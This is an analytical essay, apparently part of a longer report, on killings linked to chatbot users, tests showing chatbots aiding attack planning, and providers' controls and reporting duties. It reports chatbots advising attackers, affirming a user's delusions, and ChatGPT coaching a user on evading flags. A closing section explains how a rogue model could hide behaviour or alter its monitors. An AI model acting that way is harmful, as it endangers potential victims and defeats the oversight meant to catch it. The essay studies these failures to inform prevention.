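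Here, the wish to kill comes from the customer who orders the murders. A gang leader can order several murders in one week and plan for them to happen close together. The attackers may know nothing about each other, but their decisions are not independent, because they are all following orders from the same person. The app carries the orders and need not advise or encourage the attackers.

In December 2025, Europol reported that an international taskforce against this kind of violence had made 193 arrests in its first six months:

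- 84 people who had recruited others
- 63 who had carried out or planned violent crimes
- 40 who had provided other help
- 6 who had instigated the violence

For every instigator they arrested, the police arrested about ten people who had planned or carried out attacks. The true ratio is uncertain, because instigators often live abroad and are harder to catch. As with a militia, detectives can follow messages and payments from one attacker to the people behind several other attackers. In many-user violence, they would find only the killer's own conversations with the chatbot at the end of that search.

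## What killings by chatbot users and tests of chatbots show

Investigators have found conversations like this after real attacks. Between January 2025 and August 2026, police, prosecutors or victims' families linked chatbots to at least eleven attacks, which killed 20 people besides the attackers. The chatbot was DeepSeek in the Prestatyn attack and ChatGPT in the others.

| Place | Date | Deaths, without attackers | Alleged role of the chatbot | Legal position |
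|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, US | January 2025 | 0 | Adviser: answered questions about preparations | Attacker died |
| Readfield, Maine, US | February 2025 | 1 | Unclear: very heavy use by a man with delusions | State psychologist testified in court |
| Florida State University, US | April 2025 | 2 | Adviser: answered practical questions up to the last minutes | Not-guilty plea; trial due in June 2027 |
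| Pirkkala, Finland | May 2025 | 0 | Adviser: months of research | Court documents describe the queries |
| Greenwich, Connecticut, US | August 2025 | 1 | Encourager: agreed with delusions about the victim | Attacker died; family is suing OpenAI |
| Ilfov, Romania | October 2025 | 1 | Adviser: answered questions about preparations | Court ordered a trial in July 2026 |
| Prestatyn, Wales | October 2025 | 1 | Adviser: answered a question about the attack after first refusing | Murder case against the victim's son |
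| Seoul, South Korea | January–February 2026 | 2 | Adviser: answered questions about what could be fatal | Murder charge |
| Tumbler Ridge, Canada | February 2026 | 8 | Adviser and encourager | Attacker died; alleged accomplice pleaded not guilty |
| Tampa, Florida, US | April 2026 | 2 | Adviser: answered a question about concealing a death | Arrest; prosecutors allege murder |
| Acton, Massachusetts, US | August 2026 | 2 | Unclear: stories and questions about killing relatives | Not-guilty plea; suspect in custody |

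Most of the alleged help is advice, and no published account of these cases describes an AI agent carrying out part of an attack. The advice varied widely. The boy who stabbed three girls in Pirkkala made hundreds of queries over nearly four months, according to court documents cited in the magazine Mother Jones. In Tampa, the user allegedly asked what to do with a body, and the answer could affect a killer's chance of arrest but not whether the victim dies. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given only information that was already public.

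Sometimes it is unclear who was using the chatbot. Romanian prosecutors say a 12-year-old girl used ChatGPT while helping a woman prepare to kill an 83-year-old man. According to Adevărul's *O fetiță de 12 ani ar fi ajutat la pregătirea unei crime*, the woman's lawyer replied that someone else might have had the phone and that the police might not have extracted all the queries. The court rejected her objections and ordered a trial.

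In Acton, the chatbot may not have contributed to the killings. Prosecutors say that the 17-year-old accused of killing his mother and brother had used ChatGPT to make up "fantasy stories" about his family's deaths. But his family had already hidden the knives from him because of his behaviour over the past year, according to CP24's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026). The stories could have strengthened a wish to kill, or just expressed one. Prosecutors also allege that hours before his mother died, he asked ChatGPT about killing her, which they called "obvious planning", according to Boston 25 News' *Acton teen accused of killing mother, brother due in court* (2026). If so, the chat is good evidence of his intention, but not much evidence of where the intention came from.

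According to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), the FBI arrested a person in October 2026 who had allegedly given the Tumbler Ridge attacker advice and money, and who talked with the attacker online every day. The accused has pleaded not guilty. If the charge is true, the attacker had both a human and a chatbot to consult, and it would be hard to say how much either contributed to the attack.

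### A year of messages before the Florida State shooting

The fullest public account of an attacker's chats concerns the shooting at Florida State University on 17 April 2025, which killed two people and injured six. A reporter for Mother Jones obtained a year of the accused man's ChatGPT logs and read all his prompts and the replies that seemed relevant. The accused man had sent more than 6,600 messages, about 18 a day. He has pleaded not guilty. The television station WTXL reports that the state plans to seek the death penalty and that his trial should start on 8 June 2027.

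Many of the messages were about coursework, sports or video games. Dozens of other conversations showed a lonely, suicidal man with an interest in extremist violence. A year before the shooting, he asked whether the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing could have been justified. ChatGPT answered that such an attack is never acceptable, and he disagreed. Three months before the shooting, he called himself an "incel", a term for men who blame women for their lack of a sexual relationship. A month before it, he described a different attack he might carry out, and ChatGPT discussed how destructive it would be.

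ChatGPT repeatedly suggested crisis lines and other support. Late on the night before the shooting, he asked whether suicide was a sin, and it offered to pray with him and to help him find "real support". About ten hours later he began asking about guns and mass shootings. He asked 19 such questions over nearly three hours, the last about three minutes before the shooting began, and ChatGPT answered each one in detail.

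The logs are strong evidence that the chatbot acted as an adviser, but much weaker evidence that its advice made the attack more deadly. The gunman's final question was about a gun that then failed, and he killed with another one. He already had the weapons, and although ChatGPT had also answered questions about the second gun that morning, it gave basic information that he could have found in a manual.

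Unlike a manual, ChatGPT ended many of its answers with an offer of more help, which might have kept his attention on the attack when he could have been doing something else. Readers of the logs cannot tell whether this happened, because the logs do not show what he would have done without the conversation.

ChatGPT's part in his motives is also hard to describe as simple encouragement. Its replies rejected political violence at least once and often recommended that he get help, but some elaborated on violent ideas he had brought up. A friend who had heard all of this for a year might have told somebody. That is a reason to blame the chatbot only if it took the place of such a friend, and it may not have, because he was already lonely.

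OpenAI denies responsibility and argues in court that it is not liable when people use factual information to commit crimes, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). The defendant's lawyers have asked prosecutors for everything they have learned about OpenAI, including anything that might reduce his punishment. A trial could therefore produce new evidence about the chatbot, but each party presenting it would benefit from a particular account of the chatbot's influence.

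### Delusions that a chatbot agrees with

The Greenwich case is better evidence for encouragement, because ChatGPT's replies were about the victim. A man killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself after long conversations with the chatbot. In a lawsuit, his family's lawyers allege that it fed his paranoid beliefs, including the belief that she had tried to poison him. According to Mother Jones, ChatGPT affirmed that the supposed poisoning attempt was a "betrayal". The lawsuit seems to be the first to claim that ChatGPT encouraged a murder.

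A person who believes a relative is poisoning them has a motive for violence that they would not otherwise have, so a chatbot that confirms the belief may help create that motive. But people had such delusions, and occasionally killed because of them, long before chatbots existed. To know whether ChatGPT made the difference, we would need to know whether the man's belief would have weakened if the chatbot had disputed it, or if he had never used one. A doctor who had treated him throughout might have an informed opinion, but a reader of the chat logs can see only that his belief and the chatbot's agreement with it developed over the same period.

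In Readfield, a man killed his wife, whom he believed to be part machine. A state psychologist testified that the man had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day. Such heavy use could worsen a mental illness, but it could also result from one.

Two other cases involved no murder. A Pittsburgh man who pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening 11 women had used ChatGPT as a "therapist" that helped him justify his thinking, according to court documents. A lawsuit against Google alleges that its chatbot Gemini sent a deluded man on "missions", and that on one of them he was armed and close to carrying out a mass attack near Miami's airport. He attacked nobody, and later killed himself. Google replied that its safeguards generally work well but that AI models are not perfect. If chatbots make some users more violent, threats and near misses like these should be much more common than murders,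 so an effect would be easier to detect in them.

### What threat-assessment practitioners see

Threat assessment specialists, who usually come from mental health care and the police, gather information about people who might become violent and decide how to intervene. Five leaders in the field from the United States and Canada, most of them speaking anonymously, told Mother Jones that dangerous cases involving chatbots were becoming more common. One had recently seen about half a dozen, mostly threats of violence at work.

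Andrea Ringrose, a practitioner in Vancouver, describes "facilitated fixation", in which vulnerable people seek validation of their feelings from a chatbot that then helps them put together a plan they could not have made themselves. Another practitioner, who has psychiatric expertise, said that getting technical information makes these rather insecure people feel powerful. If so, even useless advice could make somebody more willing to attack, which would blur the distinction between adviser and encourager. Testing only whether the information was new would not detect this effect.

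These observations deserve some weight because practitioners can compare today's cases with those they handled before chatbots. But the cases are confidential, so nobody else can check them. Practitioners also meet only people who have alarmed somebody, so they miss angry users who complained to a chatbot and calmed down.

One of the practitioners warned that individual cases do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because attackers usually have several motives and influences. Thousands of people have talked to chatbots that imitate famous murderers, but GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, similarly advises against overstating the chatbots' role in causing real violence, since many of the users may just be morbidly curious.

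Epidemiologists have a simple formula for why individual cases prove so little. Let R be the risk that a user kills, divided by the risk that the same person would have killed without the chatbot. If the chatbot prevents no killings among these users, the share of their killings that it caused is:

share caused = (R − 1) ÷ R

If the chatbot made its users 10% more likely to kill, R is 1.1 and the share of their killings that it caused is about 9%. Ten of every eleven would have happened anyway. The chatbot probably caused a typical killing only if it more than doubled the risk. An application could therefore cause thousands of deaths without anyone being able to show that it probably caused any particular one. Shocking chat logs could also accumulate around an application that had caused no deaths, so it is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and blame an application for killings it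 didn't cause.

### Ten chatbots and 720 responses

Tests avoid some of these problems because researchers can put the same questions to every chatbot. CCDH and CNN ran the best-known test in November and December 2025 and published the results in March 2026. Cueto's *Most AI chatbots aid in planning violent attacks* reports that the testers ran 18 scenarios, including school attacks and political assassinations, and analysed 720 responses. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that they used accounts posing as 13-year-old boys. The testers gave clues to a violent purpose, such as racist remarks, before asking for practical help.

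| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Helped in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Helped in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Helped in 61% |
| Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI, Replika | Each helped in more than half |
| Snapchat My AI | Refused in 54% |
| Claude | Helped in 31%, refused in 68% |

Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* gives the figures for Perplexity and Meta AI, and Voronoi, which publishes data graphics, gives those for Claude. ChatGPT's figure is from the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*, whose title comes from DeepSeek's sign-off to a supposed assassin. My AI's figure, from the website AI Productivity, is the least certain.

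On average, the chatbots helped about three-quarters of the time and discouraged violence in 12% of responses. Most of that 12% came from Claude, which discouraged violence in 76% of its responses. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other nine discouraged violence in only about 5% of theirs on average. Besides helping, Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases, or about one in ten of its responses on the same assumption.

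The most useful result is that the chatbots differed in how often they refused. Two of the ten companies trained or filtered their chatbots to refuse more often, so the other eight presumably could have too. But even the chatbot that refused most often helped in nearly a third of its responses.

With about 72 responses per product, a figure such as Claude's 31% has a margin of error of around 11 percentage points, so small differences between products mean little. The gap between Claude's refusal rate and My AI's, for example, could be chance. Responses within one scenario probably resemble each other, which would make the real margins wider. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* called the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour but still striking, which seems fair.

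The testers did not put the same questions to a search engine, so the test measured whether chatbots gave help, but not whether they gave more help than a search engine would. A chatbot could also score well and still be dangerous, because a scripted test does not reproduce months of conversation with a lonely person. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken during very long conversations.

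Meta said it had immediately fixed the problem the test identified and had contacted police more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. Google replied that the testers had used an older model that no longer powers Gemini, and that some of the model's answers had been appropriate. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since improved its model's refusals. Google's point about the older model will apply to almost any published test, because companies replace models every few months. Google's reply would be more convincing with results for the new model, but no one seems to have published a repeat of the test on newer models.

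Later, smaller tests suggest that the problem persisted into spring 2026. In March and April, a reporter for Mother Jones asked ChatGPT practical questions that would interest an attacker and got detailed answers, even after he hinted at his supposed purpose. One person ran these tests on one product, again without comparing the answers with web search results. People also ask such questions for innocent reasons, so a chatbot that refused to answer them would turn away many users who meant no harm.

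ISD

### What would show uplift

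## What the provider of the application can do

The killers in many-user violence would have little in common except that they all used one company's application. That company can read what they write, refuse to help them, close their accounts and change the product for everybody. Planning a murder with a chatbot leaves a record on the provider's servers, whereas an ordinary murder can be planned without writing anything down.

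A shared application also makes prevention harder. A flaw reaches every user as fast as a repair does, and the provider has to find a few dangerous conversations among a vast number of harmless ones. Crime novelists, worried parents and people following the news ask many of the same questions as someone planning a killing, so each of that person's requests may look ordinary.

### From refusal to repair

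OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company tries to prevent violence by its users. It trains its models to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence, while still answering neutral questions about history or prevention. Refusing takes almost no effort and doesn't require an employee to read the conversation. It can stop a user who needs advice and would struggle to find it elsewhere. Few people planning an ordinary murder are in that position, and a refusal may not weaken their wish to kill.

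Refusal rates differ between products, as CCDH's test of ten chatbots showed. HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* reports that in a comparison by the think tank Tech Against Terrorism, ChatGPT refused 48% of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, while other models refused 80%. HeadTopics is a news aggregator and gets the date of the Tumbler Ridge attack wrong, so these figures need confirmation.

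A provider can also refuse more requests, though it will then turn away more innocent people. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced such a change in October 2026. ChatGPT will give users of all ages less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking and even if the detail is easy to find elsewhere. It will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that one aim is to avoid adding to attackers' notoriety. This might make imitation less appealing, although withholding facts that anyone can look up does little to reduce a killer's abilities.

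Software also scans conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI uses classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known ones. Hash-matching can recognise a known image of child abuse, but not a newly written plan. Some of the software looks for patterns across a long conversation, since a message that seems harmless alone may be worrying after 50 others. Only software can monitor hundreds of millions of people, but it often cannot distinguish a real plan from a short story.

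When the software flags an account, trained employees read the conversation around the flagged message and look at the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for deeper investigation. Their review protects many harmless users from losing their accounts, but the reviewers know little about someone beyond what the user has typed. They cannot ask the family whether something has changed or find out whether there is a gun in the house.

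A ban ends the application's help, at least for a while. OpenAI says it also closes a banned user's other accounts, tries to stop them from opening new ones, and lets them appeal. But the person is still free, may be angrier than before, and can go to another chatbot whose provider knows nothing about them. The first provider can then no longer monitor them.

OpenAI has added some milder measures. According to Constantin, ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and the company may pause an account after several such chats. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their child's get an alert if OpenAI closes the child's account over violence. A parent may be able to act on a threat that is too vague for the police, but the alerts don't help with adults who live alone or who intend to attack the parent.

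Referring a user to the police is the only control that can physically stop a killer, but it also does the most harm when it is a mistake. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to refer cases that its reviewers judged to be "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. A stricter threshold for referral sends the police to fewer innocent people, but it also means that the company fails to report more killers.

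Finally, the provider can repair or withdraw the model for everybody, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The provider doesn't need to work out which users are dangerous to do this. It is also the best remedy if the application encourages violence, because the encouragement stops even for users whom no software flagged. But somebody has to notice the flaw first, and a repair doesn't change what a user has come to believe over months of conversation.

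### Tumbler Ridge

The attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shows how several of these controls can fail one after another. In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account for violent content. Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that about a dozen employees then reviewed the posts. The user had discussed an attack on a real place, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

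The employees disagreed about what to do, and Mother Jones reports that some urged the company to alert the authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and banned the account. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president for global policy, later wrote to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" and that the case fell below its threshold. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that OpenAI was worried about "over-enforcement" and thought that police arriving unannounced could harm young people.

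The user quickly switched to a second ChatGPT account and kept it until the attack, eight months after the ban. Over those months, the user talked with ChatGPT about weapons, suicide and fantasies of mass shootings. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT advised the user on how to avoid another flag. At least once, it also refused a question about weapons for safety reasons and then answered the same question. Refusal, flagging and the system for catching banned users all failed on this account.

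On 10 February 2026, the user killed two relatives at home and six people at the local secondary school, then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the police about the first account only after the attack. It discovered the second account when the attacker's name became public, and reported it to the police too.

OpenAI had an opportunity to warn the police in June 2025, but nobody knows whether a referral would have saved those eight people. The police would have had eight months to act, and might have learned things OpenAI apparently did not know, such as the user's history of psychiatric hospitalisation. But they might also have visited once, found no crime and closed the file. British Columbia's premier at the time, David Eby, went further and said it "looks like" OpenAI had the opportunity to prevent the killings, according to the Lethbridge Herald's *Why forcing AI firms to report online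 threats may not be simple* (2026).

Federal ministers summoned the company to Ottawa on 24 February, and O'Leary sent her letter two days later. She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to attack without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the account it banned in June. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on how sensitive the automated flagging is.

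O'Leary's letter says that work on the criteria started "several months ago", which probably means before the attack. If OpenAI had already loosened the criteria by then, it could have reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old criteria and might have referred this one in time. Her letter does not mention such a review. It would probably take little work, because employees have already read the conversations.

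The looser referral criteria would not have helped with the second account, because they apply only to cases that reach a reviewer and OpenAI did not know who was using the account. Catching this user again would have required better detection, which is harder to promise than a change in criteria.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised publicly for not alerting the police, but the company did not publish the conversations. British Columbia sued OpenAI in California in September 2026. The company had refused to give the province the attacker's chats, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). Also in September, Mother Jones revealed ChatGPT's advice on avoiding flags, and in November it published more of the conversations. Niki Sharma, the province's departing attorney general, said that "big tech has been left to regulate itself"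 for too long (CityNews, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’*, 2026).

More evidence should come from lawsuits by victims and their families. According to Global News, a US judge has rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the logs secret and ordered their release on 8 December, except for some names and any specific instructions for making weapons. The judge said a central issue in the cases is how ChatGPT replied to a user who claimed to be a minor with mental health problems. The logs may also show how the second account went unnoticed for so long.

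This case is famous because the user went on to kill people, so it doesn't show by itself that OpenAI should report everyone who writes such things. To judge the decision of June 2025 fairly, we would need to know how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

### 120,000 false alarms

Even a very accurate detector mostly flags harmless people when the people it is looking for are rare. The reason is the base rate, which means how common something is in the whole population before any other evidence is considered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an application has 1.2 billion users and 1,000 of them are really planning to kill somebody. The provider's software detects 99% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in every 10,000 other users. Then:

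true flags = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

false flags ≈ 1,200,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 120,000

share of flags that are right = 990 ÷ (990 + 120,000) ≈ 0.8%

Only about one in 122 flagged users is a planner. Catching every planner would hardly help, because it would add just ten correct flags. For half of the flags to be correct, the software could flag only about one in 1.2 million harmless users, 120 times fewer than in the example.

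The flags are still useful. A flagged user is about 10,000 times as likely to be a planner as a user picked at random, and 121,000 people are far easier to check than 1.2 billion. But an error rate for such a system means little without the period it covers, because the period affects how many reviewers the company needs. At 20 minutes per flag, about 22 people could review all 121,000 users in a year. If the software made that many mistakes every week, there would be more than 6 million false flags a year, and the company would need over 1,100 reviewers.

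Reviewers also make mistakes, and the referral threshold determines which kind they make more often. The table continues the example with three invented thresholds. At the low threshold, reviewers refer 98% of the planners they see and 10% of the harmless people. At the middle one, they refer 90% and 1%, and at the high one, 50% and 0.1%.

| Referral threshold | Planners referred | Harmless people referred | Share of referrals that are right | Planners missed |
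|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 970 | 12,000 | 7% | 30 |
| Middle | 891 | 1,200 | 43% | 109 |
| High | 495 | 120 | 80% | 505 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds 396 more planners and sends the police to 1,080 more harmless people, or about three for each extra planner. Many people would accept that. Lowering it from middle to low finds only 79 more planners and sends the police to 10,800 more harmless people, or about 137 for each extra planner. That is much harder to defend, especially since many planners would never carry out their plans.

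At the high threshold, reviewers see about half of the planners and decide not to report them. If one of these planners went on to kill, the company would have a file showing that it had been warned, as in Tumbler Ridge. Any workable threshold will produce some files like this, so a single one does not prove that the threshold was too high, though a large number might.

The example's assumptions favor the detector. The 1.2 billion users would commit about 61,000 killings a year anyway, so the 1,000 planners can only be the few who reveal their plans in conversation. Someone who kills in a sudden rage may have typed nothing beforehand. A detection rate of 99% is also optimistic, since some users would hide their intentions and others would be too vague to detect.

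OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for that number. The number could reflect a strict threshold that misses many people planning violence, or there could be few such people to find. To distinguish between these explanations, outsiders would need to know how many accounts the software flagged, how many of them employees reviewed, and what the police found when they followed up. OpenAI could include these figures in its first Community Safety Report, planned for early 2027, and in the updates it plans to publish every six months.

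Users may also change their behaviour once they know that the provider might report them. Some people planning violence would stop confiding in the chatbot, so they would lose its help, but the provider would lose the warning their messages gave. Some people who only wanted to talk about violent thoughts would stop as well. If the chatbot had been calming them down, stricter reporting could even lead to deaths. No one has measured any of these effects.

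### Should providers have to report?

US and Canadian law allowed OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge user but did not require it to. Van Dort explains that a US law, the Stored Communications Act, generally forbids communication services from giving customers' data to the government but makes an exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Canadian privacy law has a similar exception.

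The American law may not even cover chatbots. In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. That ruling concerned the secrecy of court records, not reports to the police, but it leaves providers unsure which rules bind them.

The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires large online platforms to promptly tell the authorities about content that suggests a serious threat to someone's life or safety. The Act was written mainly for services that host what users post, so it is less clear how far the duty extends to a private conversation with a chatbot.

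Van Dort wants a similar duty in the United States, modelled on the duty to report child sexual abuse material. American providers do not have to search for that material, but if they learn of it, they must report it to a national tipline, which passes the reports on to the police. The largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 if they fail to report. Van Dort proposes that when a provider's software flags content as a serious threat, the provider send it to a tipline for violence, which would ask a body of experts whether to involve the police. This would leave the hard decisions to experts rather than to a company with a reputation and profits to protect.

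An expert body could apply one threshold to every provider, and would notice if someone banned by one company moved to another. But it would face the same base rate. In the invented example, the tipline would receive 121,000 flags, 120,000 of them about harmless people whose private conversations strangers would then have. Child abuse images are also easier to handle than violent conversations, because possessing one is already a crime and hash-matching can identify known ones, while describing a violent fantasy to a chatbot is usually legal.

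Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, is torn about a reporting duty. She thinks the police should hear about serious concerns even when no attack is imminent, which would probably have covered the account in Tumbler Ridge. But she told the Canadian Press in the Lethbridge Herald that requiring companies to report every suspicion is "just not workable", because the police could not handle that many reports and many would concern behaviour that isn't really a problem. She also expects that any legal minimum would be close to the policy OpenAI says it already had.

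If Laidlaw is right about that, a legal duty to report might have made no difference in June 2025. OpenAI's leaders had concluded that the threat was not imminent, so a law covering only imminent threats would not have required them to report it. The wording of the threshold matters at least as much as whether reporting is compulsory. Van Dort concedes that a duty might not settle cases like this one.

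Owen and Hayes object to relying on companies to report dangerous conversations. Reporting requires companies to monitor private conversations on a scale that Owen and Hayes think "sits uneasily" with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. They also see it as a last resort, used only once harm is close. They would prefer a regulator that knows each company's threshold for calling the police and can make the company fix a dangerous design. Such a regulator seems especially suitable for a chatbot that encourages violence, since reporting its users one by one wouldn't change the chatbot.

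Privacy is a weaker objection to reporting than to monitoring, because OpenAI already scans conversations and has employees read some of them. A reporting duty would mostly change who else sees the flagged ones. But it could push companies to monitor more, and to report more than they should. Dehaas, in *The Safe Social Media Act is a threat to free speech*, argues that companies facing huge fines for harmful posts will remove anything close to the line. He cites a study in which 99.7% of the comments that had disappeared from a sample of German Facebook pages were legal. That figure does not show who removed the comments or why. Still, companies would have the same incentive to report too many people if they were fined for each killer they missed but not for each innocent person they reported.

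Canada's government considered a reporting duty in 2021 but dropped the idea after strong opposition. It introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026, four months after the attack (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation*). The bill would require chatbot companies to act responsibly, and *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (paNOW, 2026) describes protocols for intervening in crises that involve self-harm, suicide or violence. How much that would require depends on details still to come. British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted.

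A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on the bill on 19 November, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official assessment of the bill's effects on constitutional rights, explains that a law allowing searches of private material must not intrude more than is reasonably necessary. A duty to report anything suspicious would therefore probably be harder to defend in court than a narrow one.

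A separate Canadian bill would make it easier for the police to demand data from companies, sometimes without a warrant. It would also require electronic services to keep more metadata, such as records of when people communicated. The Korea Times' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access* (2026) reports that the House of Commons has passed the bill and that the Senate proposed amendments on 25 November. More than 20 civil society groups oppose it. These powers might help detectives discover that killers in different cities had used the same application, but only after the killings, and almost all the stored records would be about people not suspected of any crime.

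Australia is also focusing on how companies design their products. TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create ‘emotional intimacy’* (2026) reports that a bill for a "digital duty of care" passed the lower house on 28 October and awaits debate in the Senate. The bill would ban chatbots that try to create emotional intimacy with their users. If attachment to a chatbot makes its encouragement of violence more persuasive, the ban could address users' motives for violence, which a reporting duty cannot do.

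### The same controls against one dangerous model

These controls would work differently if the danger came from one model pursuing its own goals. The table's last column is inferred from how each control works.

| Control | Against many separate users | Against one dangerous model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Blocks some advice and practical help | Unreliable, because the dangerous model is the one refusing |
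| Automated flagging | Mostly false alarms, because planners are rare | Few models to watch, but a capable one may hide its behaviour |
| Human review | Reviewers know little about the user's life | Reviewers can question the model and repeat tests |
| Account ban | Stops one user until they find another account | Protects that user but leaves the model running |
| Referral to police | Can stop one killer | Gives the police nobody to arrest, unless a person is directing the model |
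| Withdrawal or repair | Ends the application's contribution but leaves the users free to kill | Ends the danger if the provider controls every copy |

A provider can act on much weaker evidence against a model than it should against a person, because a false alarm does less harm. If a provider wrongly suspects a model and takes it offline for a week, the provider loses money and annoys its customers, but police don't go to an innocent person's home. A model also has no legal right to privacy, so the provider can read everything it writes.

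However, a provider may still fail to act on the evidence. In both the Hugging Face attack and Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI's systems or staff had noticed something wrong, but the company did not respond adequately.

A dangerous model might also resist the provider's controls. Users trying to avoid detection can only guess how the provider's software works, but a model acting as an agent inside the company might be able to read or alter it. Some of the monitoring software is itself AI, which the model might be able to influence. To stop such a model, the provider needs controls that the model cannot reach, such as a separate system for cutting off its computing power.

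Of the provider's controls, shutdown differs most in value between the two threats. Shutting down every copy of a rogue model would end the threat it poses, whereas shutting down a chatbot would prevent only the killings that chatbot would have caused, and some of its users might switch to another with the same flaw. Either shutdown works only if the provider holds every copy, which it no longer does once someone has stolen the model or its developer has published the weights.

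## What can be done when no provider is in the way

If somebody discusses a murder with an open-weight model running on their own computer, there is no account to close, and no company sees the conversation or decides whether to call the police. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) adds that users can easily switch off any filter the developer supplies with the model. They can also retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and thousands of text models retrained to disable their safeguards already exist.

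The developer cannot withdraw the model either once people have downloaded it. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days, but it could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. People discovered after its release that it could produce child sexual abuse material, and copies kept circulating after it was withdrawn.

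Open weights remove the danger that a single update makes the model more agreeable for everybody overnight, because a private copy changes only if its owner changes it. A flaw in the published model would still reach everyone who downloaded it, but gradually, and it would stay in their copies.

Many people also use open-weight models through a website or app, and the company that runs the site or app is a provider. It can monitor conversations and ban users, although a banned user may find another company that hosts the same model.

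### How long a head start lasts

If the best models are closed, their providers' controls give others some time to prepare before open-weight models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the most capable open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap equalled 8 points on its index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the gap at just over four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

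The gap in hacking ability may be somewhat wider. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in 2025. AISI cautions against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October 2026.

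AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to prepare. Suppose a new closed model could control a household robot well enough to injure somebody. The provider could refuse requests to do this, but an open-weight model might have the same ability about four months later. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year. People who wanted to run an equally capable model at home might therefore have to wait up to a year.

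Closed models' head start over open-weight models no longer matters for advice and encouragement. A version of GPT-4o from November 2024 scores about 129 on Epoch AI's index, while Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scores about 152. The index does not measure how well a model comforts or flatters people, but a model does not need to be among the most capable to agree with someone's grievance.

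The lag could grow, because some of the Chinese companies that make most of the capable open-weight models are becoming more careful about what they release. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their models' hacking abilities. In December 2026, DeepSeek published conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*.

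China's government has also proposed export controls on its most advanced models. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that the draft would still let foreigners use certain AI services through websites and apps. If the draft became law, more people abroad might use these models through a provider instead of downloading them. None of these measures affects the copies people already have.

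### Making open models harder to retrain

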